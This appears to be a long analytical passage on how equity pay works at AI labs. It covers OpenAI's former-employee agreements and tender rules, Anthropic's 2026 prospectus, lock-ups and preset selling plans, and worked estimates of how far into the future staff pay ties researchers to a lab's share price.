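In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. The agreement also forbade them to acknowledge that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, according to the passage Willison quotes from the report.

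The 2023 agreement gave people 60 days after leaving to sign a general release, a promise to bring no legal claims over anything that had happened up to then. If they didn't sign, OpenAI would cancel their units, including the vested ones. The clause mentioned only legal claims, but it required the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which left OpenAI room to add a ban on criticism.

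Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He conceded that its exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling it, but said he had not known about the provision and that it should never have been there. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the reply. OpenAI then wrote to former employees to drop the requirement.

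In exit documents that CNBC saw, OpenAI told departing employees that without a signed release they would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". OpenAI could therefore make units nearly worthless to their owner, perhaps for decades, without cancelling them. Former employees who had joined competitors were also excluded from the official tender offers, although OpenAI arranged private sales for them. A company spokesperson told CNBC that OpenAI had previously offered all eligible current and former staff a chance to sell at the same price, whatever they had signed.

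The agreement also let OpenAI buy out a former employee's units at any time for what it called fair market value. Former staff told CNBC that they had reported each new grant to the US tax authority as having a fair market value of $0, and some worried that the company could take their units for nothing. OpenAI said it had never done so.

In June 2024 OpenAI changed its rules on share sales. Current and former staff would have the same sales limit, people who had joined competitors could take part, and the company would no longer force anyone to sell (CNBC, *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies*, 2024). Current staff would still come first if people wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy. In that December's sale, which followed these rules, current employees could count on selling up to $10 million and former employees only $2 million. Goldman noted that three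 leaders of Anthropic who had left OpenAI in 2021 seemed to qualify.

The dispute is a problem for any calculation that takes vesting dates from a schedule. Before May 2024, a researcher who left OpenAI could keep her vested units only if she signed whatever release the company required. The scheduled dates were therefore right for researchers willing to sign, but the units of anyone who wanted to be free to criticise the company had not really vested.

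It also weakens the argument, drawn from Laux's model, that vested shares make it safer for an engineer at a private lab to object to a risky release. A dismissed OpenAI engineer who wanted to explain her objection publicly would have had to choose between speaking and keeping her units.

### From profit units to shares

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must pursue a stated mission as well as serve its shareholders. OpenAI says in *Our structure* that all its equity holders now own "the same type of traditional stock". The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26%, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former staff held the remaining 47%.

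That statement doesn't mention PPUs by name. Aspiriant's *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026) says that the restructuring converted them into common stock and that newer grants are often RSUs. It is a marketing leaflet from a wealth adviser, but the adviser has clients at OpenAI, who would have the paperwork. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the restructuring also removed the caps on profits. A profile of OpenAI's benefits by the jobs site Built In still describes a pay system built around PPUs, which is probably out of date.

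The 18-year reading no longer applies to Omar after the conversion. His units became shares, which he can keep for as long as he likes and which can trade on an exchange if OpenAI lists. The 2023 agreement had barred sales on a securities market.

The newer RSUs may have a different horizon. Aspiriant tells its clients that they may owe income tax on RSUs when a "liquidity event" occurs, such as a tender offer or a listing. American employees normally owe that tax when RSUs vest, which suggests that some of these awards vest fully only after such an event. If so, the original formula would give OpenAI's newer staff a longer pay duration than colleagues with PPUs, even if both groups could sell on the same days.

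### The end of the vesting cliff

In December 2025 OpenAI stopped making new staff wait before any of their equity vested. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, says the wait had been one year, but Built In says six months. Both could be right if OpenAI had shortened the wait from a year to six months before abolishing it.

Either way, pay duration hardly changes. With monthly vesting, Omar's average wait is 2.16 years with a one-year cliff and 2.04 years without one, a difference of six weeks. A six-month cliff adds less than ten days. If the two-year rule still applies, the cliff doesn't affect his access-adjusted wait, because everything that vests in his first two years becomes saleable on the same date.

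The change matters far more to someone who leaves early. If Omar resigns after eleven months with a $200,000 award, he gets nothing under a one-year cliff but keeps about $46,000 without it. The cliff also gives him a strong reason to stay another month, because $50,000 would then vest, compared with about $4,200 under the new schedule.

Walker sees the move as a response to competition for researchers. He infers that OpenAI considered missing out on talented people a bigger risk than having some of them leave after six months with a considerable sum. He also points out that OpenAI's equity is easier to sell than a typical startup's, so early vesting is worth more to its staff. Early vesting may also matter in a way he does not discuss, because a new employee who is alarmed by something she sees in her third month can now resign without losing all the equity she has earned.

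### When OpenAI might list

OpenAI submitted confidential listing papers to the SEC in the first half of 2026. Mint and Walter date the filing to June, while SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* dates it to 22 May. The filing let the SEC begin its review without committing the company to a listing date. Mint, citing the research firm PitchBook, reported that Altman had leaned towards a September listing at a valuation of $1 trillion, while the finance chief, Sarah Friar, preferred to wait until 2027.

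In September Altman ruled out going public in 2026. He said the company had a lot to do first, including "what is going to be required for safety and alignment" (Ma 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). In November, when asked whether OpenAI would be ready to list in 2027, Brockman answered "I think so. Yes" (Perez, *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*). He did not give a date.

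OpenAI can afford to wait before going public. SmartAsset cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI raised about $11 billion in early November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. But $35 billion of the $50 billion that Amazon agreed to invest depends on OpenAI either going public, reportedly by the end of 2028, or reaching artificial general intelligence.

The listing date could change the average wait for staff by about a year. Suppose OpenAI made an award on 1 January 2026 that vests monthly with no cliff. If the company lists on 1 July 2027 with a 180-day lock-up, staff can sell their first shares at the end of 2027, and the average wait is 2.5 years. If it lists at the end of 2028 with the same lock-up and holds no more tender offers before then, the average is 3.5 years. If it stays private and keeps holding a tender offer every ten months, with the two-year rule still in force, the average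 is about 2.9 years.

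## Anthropic: what the prospectus shows

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. OpenAI has never had to publish comparable figures on how many options and RSUs its staff hold, how much has vested, or what its chief executive earns. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) notes that Anthropic left its third-quarter results blank at first and filled most of them in on 2 November, so some figures below are for the end of June and others for the end of September. Share counts and prices are adjusted for a ten-for-one split on 17 September.

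### Options for early staff, RSUs for later ones

Anthropic has granted options at steadily higher strike prices. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, a Reuters story, the strike price averaged 52 cents for options outstanding at the end of 2023 and $1.30 for those granted in 2024. The chief executive's options had a strike price of $2.38 in June 2025 and $17.66 in February 2026. At the end of September 2026, staff held 1.77 billion options with an average strike price of $2.91, so most of them must date from 2025 or earlier.

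The finance chief, Krishna Rao, received 14 million options when he joined in 2024. Financial Express (2026) reports that a quarter vested after one year and the rest vest monthly over the next three. OpenAI's profit units vested on the same schedule, which has an average wait of 2.16 years.

Anthropic's RSUs have a service condition and a listing condition. NDTV Profit (2026) reports that most require four years of service, and that the registration statement for the listing also had to take effect, meaning the SEC had to clear the company to sell its shares to the public. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) reports that 1.03 billion RSUs had not yet met the service condition on listing day.

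Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026, so more than four-fifths of its staff joined in those 21 months. Many of them probably hold mostly RSUs, and until November 2026 they had nothing to sell.

### What the expense figures mean

When a company awards shares, it records their value as an expense over the period in which employees earn them. At the end of June, Anthropic had $23.7 billion of RSU expense still to record, over a weighted-average period of 2.1 years. It had another $3.1 billion for other awards, over 1.3 years. These periods often measure something other than pay duration.

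At the end of 2025, Rao had 8,166,670 unvested options, which would vest in 28 equal monthly instalments. If Anthropic spreads the remaining expense evenly, it will take 28 months to record. But the average wait for the options to vest is only 14.5 months, because the first instalment vests within a month and the last after 28. For any award that vests evenly, the average wait is about half the expense period.

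Anthropic's other figures suggest that halving the 2.1 years for RSUs too would be a mistake. If a typical four-year RSU award had 2.1 years left until its last instalment, staff would already have earned nearly half of it. Anthropic would then have had to record about half of the total cost as soon as the listing made the RSUs vest. It disclosed that a listing on 30 June would have led to a charge of $2.9 billion, only 11% of the total. Most of the RSUs, measured by cost, must therefore have been new.

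The likely explanation is that when an award depends on more than service, as this one does, American accounting rules treat each instalment as a separate award, so the disclosed period is already an average across instalments. A new four-year award that vests quarterly has an average wait of 2.13 years, almost exactly the disclosed figure. The 2.1 years is therefore probably close to the real average wait for RSUs, although it gives extra weight to expensive recent awards and to later instalments.

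The expense figures are also a poor guide to how much staff earn. Anthropic recorded $1.2 billion of share-based pay in 2025 and $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, but neither figure includes RSUs, because the company did not yet consider the listing probable. Dividing those totals by headcount, as Dagens PS did for OpenAI's British subsidiary, would leave out most of the equity that recent hires received. The same calculation for the last quarter of 2026 would overstate pay, because that quarter includes the charge for RSUs that staff earned earlier.

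### A holdings measure for all the options

The prospectus allows a rough estimate of the holdings measure, which is the average time until the equity people own vests, counting vested equity as zero. At the end of June, outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion more than the cost of exercising them, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Vested options made up $50.1 billion of this, so 49% of the value was unvested.

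The strike prices are so low that each option gains or loses almost as much as a share, so fractions of value are a reasonable substitute for the sensitivities in the formula. If the 1.3-year expense period is an average across instalments, the holdings measure is 0.49 × 1.3 = 0.64 years. If the period runs to the last instalment, the average wait is about 0.65 years and the holdings measure is 0.32 years.

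The lower figure fits the pace of vesting better. By the end of September the total gain had risen to $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested, leaving 39% unvested. If options kept vesting at the July-to-September rate, those unvested in June would all vest within about 14 months, with an average wait of about seven. Some will take longer, because recent grants have years left to vest.

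Adding the RSUs raises the holdings measure considerably. If the 1.03 billion RSUs have an average wait of 2.1 years and the 1.77 billion options have a holdings measure of 0.25 to 0.5 years by September, the combined figure is 0.9 to 1.1 years. Including the shares that staff already own outright would lower this figure. It also does not account for the limits on selling before the listing.

### Two chances to sell before the listing

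In the spring of 2025, Anthropic offered to buy shares from current and former employees with at least two years' service. Each could sell up to 20% of their shares, for no more than $2 million, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The dollar limit affected anyone with more than $10 million of shares. The price was the same as in the March funding round, which Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026) puts at $5.61 a share.

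Anthropic counted $1.15 million from the buyback as part of Dario Amodei's 2025 pay, and the same amount for his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. The buyback price was $5.61 a share, while the board priced options that June at $2.38. At those prices, someone who sold the full $2 million of shares would have received $1.15 million more than the board's valuation. The match suggests that both sold the maximum and that Anthropic counted the premium as pay.

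In April 2026, a much larger tender offer used investors' latest price of $25.91 a share. Current and former employees and other selected shareholders sold about 180 million shares for $4.66 billion. Protos reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei were among the sellers. Investors paid $58.90 a share a month later, and the listing price in November was $83, so the April sellers got less than a third of what their shares listed at. But they had cash seven months before colleagues whose equity was all in RSUs could sell anything.

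The two sales were ten months apart, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's recent sales. But an employee who joined Anthropic in early 2024 did not yet have two years' service at the time of the first sale. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026), citing The Information, reported that Anthropic's programmes had been smaller than OpenAI's.

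Staff could also give vested shares to charity before the listing. Anthropic matches these gifts with non-voting shares, at a one-to-one rate for people whose offer letters are dated 17 May 2024 or later. It matched employees' August 2026 donations with about 28 million shares, which it valued at $2 billion. For someone who had always planned to give her shares away, August was effectively an access date, although she could not have sold them for herself then.

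### The listing and the staged lock-up

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 on 18 November, and they closed the next day at $97.17. The company let employees other than the seven founders sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. They can sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results early next year.

| Date | Chance to sell | Price per share | Limit for staff other than founders |
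|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Company buyback | $5.61 | Two years' service; 20% of shares, up to $2 million |
| April 2026 | Tender offer | $25.91 | Not reported |
| 19 November 2026 | First day of trading | $97.17 at the close | 10% of holdings |
| Early 2027, after the 2026 results | Lock-up release | Market price | Another 35% |
| By 17 May 2027 | Largest lock-up release | Market price | Probably most of the rest |

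The largest release, of up to 3 billion shares, comes two trading days after the first-quarter results or 180 days after the prospectus date, whichever is earlier. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German market report, gives 17 May 2027 as the latest possible date. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists further releases until the third-quarter results or day 365.

Suppose an employee's vested shares follow this timetable, the 2026 results come out at the start of February, and the remaining 55% become saleable on 17 May. On average, her shares become saleable about four months after the listing, compared with six months under an ordinary 180-day lock-up. If the last 55% became saleable only a year after the listing, the average would be just over seven months.

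Other releases fall on fixed dates between 15 December and 2 February. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026) describes the first as being for small investors, each with less than 0.5% of the company. Financial Express groups these releases with the staff's first-day allowance. If staff can use them too, their average wait is shorter.

The chance to sell early had some value. The shares opened at $111.50 and had fallen to $82.79 by 25 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* (2026). An employee who sold her 10% at the first day's close got 17% more than she would have six days later.

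The lock-up adds little to the average wait of someone who joined in 2026, because most of her RSUs will vest after it ends, but it determines almost all of the horizon of someone who joined in 2022 and has kept all her equity.

### Preset selling plans

After the first two opportunities to sell, most Anthropic employees have to use a 10b5-1 plan, named after an SEC rule on insider trading. The employee commits in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date of each sale. Mint's *Anthropic may require all employees to follow preset stock sale plans* notes that listed companies usually reserve these plans for top executives and some finance and legal staff. Other employees at those companies can normally sell at any time during set periods after each earnings report.

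According to Mint's summary of a Business Insider report, an adviser to Anthropic staff said employees can set up a plan to sell shares only in a five-day window around each quarter's results. The SEC requires at least 30 days between setting up a plan and the first sale, and Anthropic requires 60 for many of its workers.

Someone who decides to sell on the day a window opens therefore waits about two months, and someone who decides just after it closes waits nearly five. The average wait is about three and a half months. People who plan ahead can avoid this delay if a plan can include unvested shares. For example, Omar could arrange in May to sell an instalment that vests in August, and his access date would be the same as his vesting date.

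The rule matters more to someone who learns bad news about the company. If Omar found a dangerous flaw in a product at an ordinary listed company, he could sell in the next window, unless the company barred him from trading or he feared breaking insider-trading law. Under Anthropic's rule, he would remain exposed to the share price for at least two months after deciding to sell, which may be long enough for the flaw to become public. But sales he had already scheduled would still go ahead.

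Mint reports that the rule is also meant to let executives discuss sensitive information with staff more openly. If that works, more employees will know about problems early, but few will be able to sell in response.

### Dario Amodei's pay for 2025

Anthropic reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, earned $17.96 million in 2025: $654,167 in salary, $4.03 million in options, $9.26 million in RSUs and $4.01 million in other compensation. Almost all of the other compensation was $2.75 million for personal security and the $1.15 million from the buyback. The original formula leaves out other compensation, which reduces the package to $13.94 million, 66% of it in RSUs.

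The options vested monthly during 2025, so they had all vested by the end of the year. The RSUs vest in twelve quarterly instalments, the first on 20 February 2026 and the last in November 2028. Measured from the end of 2025, the waits range from 0.14 to 2.89 years and average 1.5 years. Amodei's pay duration is therefore 0.66 × 1.5, or about 1.0 year.

The listing condition delays the first three instalments because the registration statement did not take effect until November 2026. This delay raises the average wait for the RSUs to 1.6 years.

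The lock-up lengthens the duration further. The founders generally cannot sell until two trading days after the third-quarter results for 2027 or day 365, whichever is earlier. If that date is 18 November 2027, the first seven instalments can be sold that day, the eighth vests two days later, and the other four vest during 2028. The average wait until access is 2.1 years, which gives an access-adjusted duration of about 1.4 years if the options still count as zero.

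| Assumption | Average wait for the RSUs (years) | Duration of salary, options and RSUs (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Service dates only | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Service dates and the listing condition | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Founders' lock-up to 18 November 2027 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| The same, with the early release of 29% | 1.8–2.0 | 1.2–1.3 |
| Full lock-up, options saleable in April 2026 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Full lock-up, options saleable in November 2027 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

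The fourth row accounts for a clause that lets the founders transfer up to 29% of their holdings starting at the first-quarter results or day 180. Its lower figure applies if Amodei uses that allowance for this award first, and the higher one if he spreads it evenly over everything he owns.

The last two rows correct an assumption that doesn't fit the options well, because Amodei could not have sold shares from them at the end of 2025, when Anthropic was private. His first chance to sell was the tender offer in April 2026, and any shares he kept came under the founders' lock-up. The figure of 1.4 years is therefore a little low.

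Other choices matter less. Anthropic valued each RSU at $5.39 but gave the options a strike price of $2.38, the board's estimate of a share's value that June. Valuing both awards at a share price of $2.38, with the options worth 48% of that, as in the earlier example, still gives a pay duration of about 1.05 years. Treating the other compensation as immediate pay has a larger effect, lowering the vesting figure to 0.8 years and the access figure to 1.1. But spending on a bodyguard doesn't compete with shares for Amodei's attention, and the buyback money was for shares from earlier years.

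Counted from the award date, as in the study by Gopalan and colleagues, the chief executive's RSUs take an average of 2.07 years to vest, and the duration of the whole pay package is 1.4 or 1.5 years, depending on how the options are counted. That is about the same as the study's 1.44-year average for chief executives.

### A year's pay beside a founder's stake

Amodei's pay for 2025 is a poor guide to his incentives because he already owned so much of Anthropic. Each founder sold 3,378,378 shares in the listing for $280 million. That was about 1.4% of each founder's stake, according to Bourgi's *Elon Musk didn't sell a single share in SpaceX's record $85.7B IPO*, so each owned about 240 million shares. Amodei's 2025 award was 1.7 million RSUs and 1 million options, which together cover fewer shares than he sold in the listing.

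At the end of 2025 the RSUs were his only reported unvested equity. Averaging their 1.5-year wait over 240 million shares gives a holdings measure of about four days. With access dates in place of vesting dates, the measure on listing day is ten months, because he can sell up to 29% of his remaining shares after about six months and the rest after a year. The lock-up accounts for the whole difference, which will disappear by November 2027.

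The founders' control of the company also doesn't oblige them to keep their shares. They hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a single special share, and Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that each founder can sell or give away 98% of the stock they owned at the listing before losing a say in it. They have also made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their equity. A founder who intends to keep that pledge gains personally from only a fifth of any rise in the share price, however long the duration of their pay.

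Anthropic also protects some executives' pay if they are dismissed. Under agreements signed in October 2026, Amodei would receive two years' salary and an extra twelve months of vesting if the board dismissed him without cause. After the November 2026 instalment, eight instalments of his 2025 RSUs remained, and the extra vesting would let him keep four of them. This is close to Laux's remedy for chief executives who favour quick results because they fear dismissal. Rao has stronger protection if he loses his job around a takeover, when all his unvested equity could vest. That equity was worth $134 million at the end of 2025.

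Executives may not hedge their shares, so they cannot pass the risk of a price fall to someone else during the lock-up. Anthropic can claw back pay only after it restates its accounts. A safety failure that left the accounts correct would not trigger the policy, even if it halved the share price the week after an executive sold.

Amodei's pay for 2026 will have a different balance. His salary is now $1.38 million, and he received 2.4 million RSUs and 1.4 million options in February and another 537,430 RSUs in July. At $17.66 a share for the February RSUs and about $64 for the July ones, the RSUs alone come to $76 million. His salary is less than 2% of the package, so his pay duration for 2026 will depend almost entirely on when the equity vests.

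## Worked estimates for typical lab pay packages

Suppose an AI lab hires a researcher, Nadia, for $500,000 a year in cash and a grant of shares worth $4 million. The shares vest in equal quarterly instalments over four years, with no cliff, so $1 million vests each year. The size and terms of this package are close to what large labs seem to offer.

Her pay duration depends on when she can sell. At a listed company, she could sell each instalment as it vests. Suppose instead that a private lab holds a tender offer at the end of every year and, like OpenAI, requires staff to wait two years before selling. The wait could start at the grant or at each vesting date.

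| Part of the package | Value | Average vesting date (years) | Access date, two years from grant | Access date, two years from vesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $0.5 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shares vesting in year 1 | $1 million | 0.625 | 2 | 3 |
| Shares vesting in year 2 | $1 million | 1.625 | 2 | 4 |
| Shares vesting in year 3 | $1 million | 2.625 | 3 | 5 |
| Shares vesting in year 4 | $1 million | 3.625 | 4 | 6 |
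| Average wait for the shares | | 2.125 | 2.75 | 4.5 |
| **Duration of the package** | | **1.9** | **2.4** | **4.0** |

Shares make up eight-ninths of the package, so the last row is eight-ninths of the row above it. Nadia's pay duration is 1.9 years if she can sell on vesting, 2.4 years if the wait runs from the grant, and 4.0 years if it runs from vesting.

Fortune (2025) reported a third version of OpenAI's rule, in which a sale was open to people who had spent at least two years at the company. For a grant that Nadia receives on joining, the sale dates are the same as under a wait counted from the grant date. But if she received an identical package after two years' service, she could sell each instalment at the next offer, and her duration would be 2.2 years.

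### Evidence on real packages

Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) gives a salary range of $350,000 to $500,000, and another version on the company's own site gives $315,000 to $340,000. Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make* lists $170,000 to $490,000 for software engineers, $180,000 to $235,000 for support staff and up to $685,000 for the best-paid role. Nadia's $500,000 is therefore near the top of the usual range for technical staff.

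The size of share grants is harder to establish. OpenAI's share-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* figure cited by Fortune (2026). Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that most researchers at leading labs earn roughly $1 million a year in total, based on Levels.fyi pay data for OpenAI researchers. Nadia's total of $1.5 million a year, including vesting shares, is between Epoch's estimate and OpenAI's average share-based pay plus salary.

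As another rough check, Anthropic had $23.7 billion of unrecorded RSU expense, according to IBTimes UK, or about $4.5 million for each of its 5,300 employees in September. A few very large awards pull this average up, so a typical employee probably has less.

Estimating duration doesn't require a precise grant size. If Nadia earned $1 million a year, half of it in shares, her four-year grant would be worth $2 million and her duration would be 1.7 years. If her shares were worth $1.5 million a year, the grant would be worth $6 million and her duration would be 2.0 years. Mint's *OpenAI staff cashed out 6.6 billion dollars in one day, says report* mentions $300 million packages that Meta offered to some top researchers. If those vested evenly over four years, their duration would be only 2.1 years, because no package on this schedule can exceed 2.125.

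The assumption of no cliff follows OpenAI's current practice. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that the company shortened its cliff to six months in April 2025 before abolishing it. xAI made a similar change that summer.

### Alphabet and Meta

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta are both listed companies, so the 1.9-year estimate is the closest match for their AI researchers. Alphabet's staff receive ordinary non-voting shares as their RSUs vest, generally over four years (Alphabet, 2026). They may not trade while they have important information that the public doesn't.

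Alphabet reports that it will record the cost of its unvested RSUs over an average of 2.6 years, and Meta reports about three years. Both periods are longer than the 2.13-year average wait for a new award that vests quarterly, so they probably run to the last instalment of each award. If so, the average wait for unvested shares is about 1.4 years at Alphabet and 1.6 at Meta. Meta's figure is higher partly because it is for the end of March, just after Meta had granted more than a third of its unvested RSUs, while Alphabet's is for the end of December.

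Anthropic's 2.1 years is probably already an average across instalments, so its staff wait longer for vesting than Alphabet's staff do.

Meta's figures imply a pay duration of about one year for its average employee, if RSUs vest quarterly over four years. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta granted RSUs worth $32.9 billion, or about $420,000 for each of its 78,000 employees. Its other employment costs, including benefits, were about $440,000 per employee per year. The true duration is somewhat higher, because this estimate leaves out grants made later in the year and counts benefits as cash.

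Meta also gave some executives and employees 19 million options in March 2026, with an average strike price of $2,788. The RSUs it granted that quarter were worth $599 each, so the options will pay nothing unless the share price more than quadruples within about five years. Their value depends heavily on Meta's distant future, but they barely change the company-wide estimate because Meta values them at only about $26 each.

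### A year without a new grant

Nadia's grant covers four years, so the lab may not give her another in her second year. If it doesn't, her award measure would fall to zero, as Omar's did, although she would still have $2 million of unvested shares at the end of that year. Including those shares gives a duration of 0.9 years.

If she cannot sell shares when they vest, the calculation should also include vested shares she is still waiting to sell. The table assumes that the share price is constant and that she sells at the first opportunity.

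| End of year | Award measure | All unvested shares, saleable on vesting | All unsold shares, two years from grant | All unsold shares, two years from vesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

The first row differs from the earlier estimates because a year of waiting has already passed. Nadia's horizon then shortens gradually instead of disappearing at the start of year two. In the last column, she still has $2 million of shares to sell after the whole grant has vested.

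### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table changes one part of the package or its terms and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Saleable on vesting | Two years from grant | Two years from vesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Cash of $200,000 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| Cash of $2 million (four years' salary) | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Tender offers every six months | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
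| Tender offers every two years | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Each yearly offer five weeks earlier | 1.9 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Limit of $1 million per person at each offer | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Limit of 20% of a person's saleable shares at each offer, no listing | 1.9 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Share price triples just after the grant, shares valued at the new price | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| 15% chance of leaving each year | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
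| Leaves after 18 months | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The terms of sale have the largest effect on pay duration. Shares make up most of Nadia's package, so each extra year before she can sell them adds almost eleven months. Cutting her salary by more than half adds less than two months if she can sell her shares as soon as they vest.

A limit on sales can have a bigger effect than the two-year wait. If every yearly offer had the 20% limit of Anthropic's 2025 buyback, the limit would add four years to Nadia's average wait, unless a listing ended it sooner. OpenAI's $30 million limit would not affect her.

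How often offers occur has a modest effect. But if each offer closes five weeks before the anniversary of Nadia's grant, the shares that vest in her first two years miss the second offer and wait almost another year. This costs her about as much as six extra months of vesting would.

Cash makes a bigger difference if the grant has to last four years. The original formula compares one year's salary with the whole $4 million, which suits executives who receive new awards every year. Nadia's grant is arguably four years' worth of equity, so it is fairer to compare it with four years' salary, which gives a duration of 1.4 years. The duration would be the same if the lab gave her $1 million of shares every year on the same vesting schedule. The 1.4-year figure is also the better one to compare with the 1.44-year average that Gopalan and his co-authors found for chief executives.

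If the share price triples, the award measure doesn't change. At the new price, Nadia has $12 million of shares, but her duration rises by less than two months if she can sell on vesting, since shares were already most of her pay. Such gains are common. The RSUs that vested at Alphabet in 2025 were worth $39.7 billion, up from $24.2 billion at grant, and OpenAI's earliest shares have risen more than a hundredfold in seven years. If there is a dollar limit on sales, a higher price can also lengthen duration because the shares take longer to sell. If Nadia could sell only $1 million a year, she would need twelve offers to sell $12 million, and with a two-year wait from the grant her duration would be 7.2 years.

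If Nadia resigns after 18 months, she keeps $1.5 million of shares and loses $2.5 million. The table assumes she can still take part in tender offers, but a rule requiring two years' service would prevent this.

### What outsiders cannot see

The most obvious gap in the data is the size of equity grants. Anthropic's 2024 advertisement *Research Engineer, Alignment Science* calls equity "a major component" of pay but leaves the amount until the offer. Anthropic's prospectus gives totals but not how they are divided among staff. The Business Times reports two outside estimates, both from models that Reuters could not verify. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimates that 598 non-founder employees will hold at least $100 million each. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that about 2,800 current and former staff could have at least $1 million of vested equity.

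Missing details about share sales change the answer more. SmartAsset notes that OpenAI's hiring materials do not set out one standard award, and that eligibility and the amount staff can sell may vary between tender offers. Little public information exists on how often labs give existing staff new grants or how large those grants are.

Nadia would need to know when the two years start, what limit applies to each sale, whether former staff can take part, and whether to expect another grant before year five. She could get most of these details from her grant agreement and her employer.

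### A long-serving employee, before and after a listing

Tomas joined the same lab years before Nadia. He has $20 million of shares, of which $18 million has vested and the other $2 million will vest in quarterly installments over the next two years. The lab will list in exactly one year and will hold no tender offers before then. Under a lock-up like Anthropic's, staff can sell 10% of their shares on the first day, 35% more after about ten weeks, and the rest after six months. Nadia has just received her $4 million grant.

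The table shows the holdings measure for both of them if the price stays constant and neither sells anything, receives a new grant or leaves.

| Date | Tomas, vesting dates | Tomas, access dates | Nadia, vesting dates | Nadia, access dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year before the listing | 0.11 | 1.36 | 2.13 | 2.32 |
| Day of the listing | 0.03 | 0.36 | 1.22 | 1.32 |
| Six months after the listing | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

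A year before the listing, Tomas's horizon is about six weeks if measured by vesting dates, even though he can't sell any shares. Measured by access dates, it is more than sixteen months. Once the lock-up ends, it falls to about three days, because he could sell almost everything he owns. A rule like Anthropic's, which makes most staff schedule their sales well in advance, would keep it at a few months.

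The listing changes Nadia's horizon much less, because most of her shares have not vested. Six months after the listing, her horizon is much longer than Tomas's, although he has far more money at stake and probably more influence over what the lab does. The lab could lengthen his horizon by giving him new shares, but even a $4 million grant like Nadia's would raise his holdings measure to only about 0.36 years.

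### How the estimates compare with project length

An average can hide how much Nadia has at stake when a project succeeds or fails. The table shows how much of her original grant she would still be waiting to sell if she always sold at the first opportunity.

| Time until the outcome affects the share price | Saleable on vesting | Two years from grant | Two years from vesting |
|---|---|---|---|
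| 6 months | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| 2.5 years | 38% | 50% | 100% |
| 3.5 years | 13% | 25% | 75% |
| 5.5 years | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 10 years | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Her pay gives her a stake in work that shows results within two or three years, but little or none in work that takes longer. With new grants every year, she would always have some unvested shares, but if she could sell shares as they vested, none would tie her to the share price more than four years ahead.

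Some of what AI companies build takes much longer than that. Alphabet said in its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* that it had been developing TPUs, its AI chips, for a decade. An engineer who worked on them from the start could have received and sold two complete four-year grants in that time. Meta says that much of its research on virtual and augmented reality may not fully pay off until the next decade. Meta's unvested RSUs will finish vesting in about three years on average. Gopalan's estimate of five to ten years for the projects that executives oversee is also longer than any of Nadia's three original estimates.

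Contracts for computing power are another example. According to InterCapital, Google and Broadcom will supply Anthropic with chips from 2027 through 2031. If Nadia had joined at the end of 2026, her whole grant would vest before the contract ended. A contract's length can overstate the commitment, though. Anthropic's agreement to rent computing power from SpaceX runs to May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice.

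Safety projects vary more in length, and there seem to be no published figures. Anthropic's job advertisements for alignment researchers include writing scripts that generate test questions for models, which might take weeks, and training models to get around the company's own safety techniques, which might take months. Nadia would still have nearly all of her grant left when she got the results. The advertisements also describe work on keeping models honest after they surpass human intelligence. If that work failed in 2036, she could have sold every share years earlier, even under the longest of the three waits.
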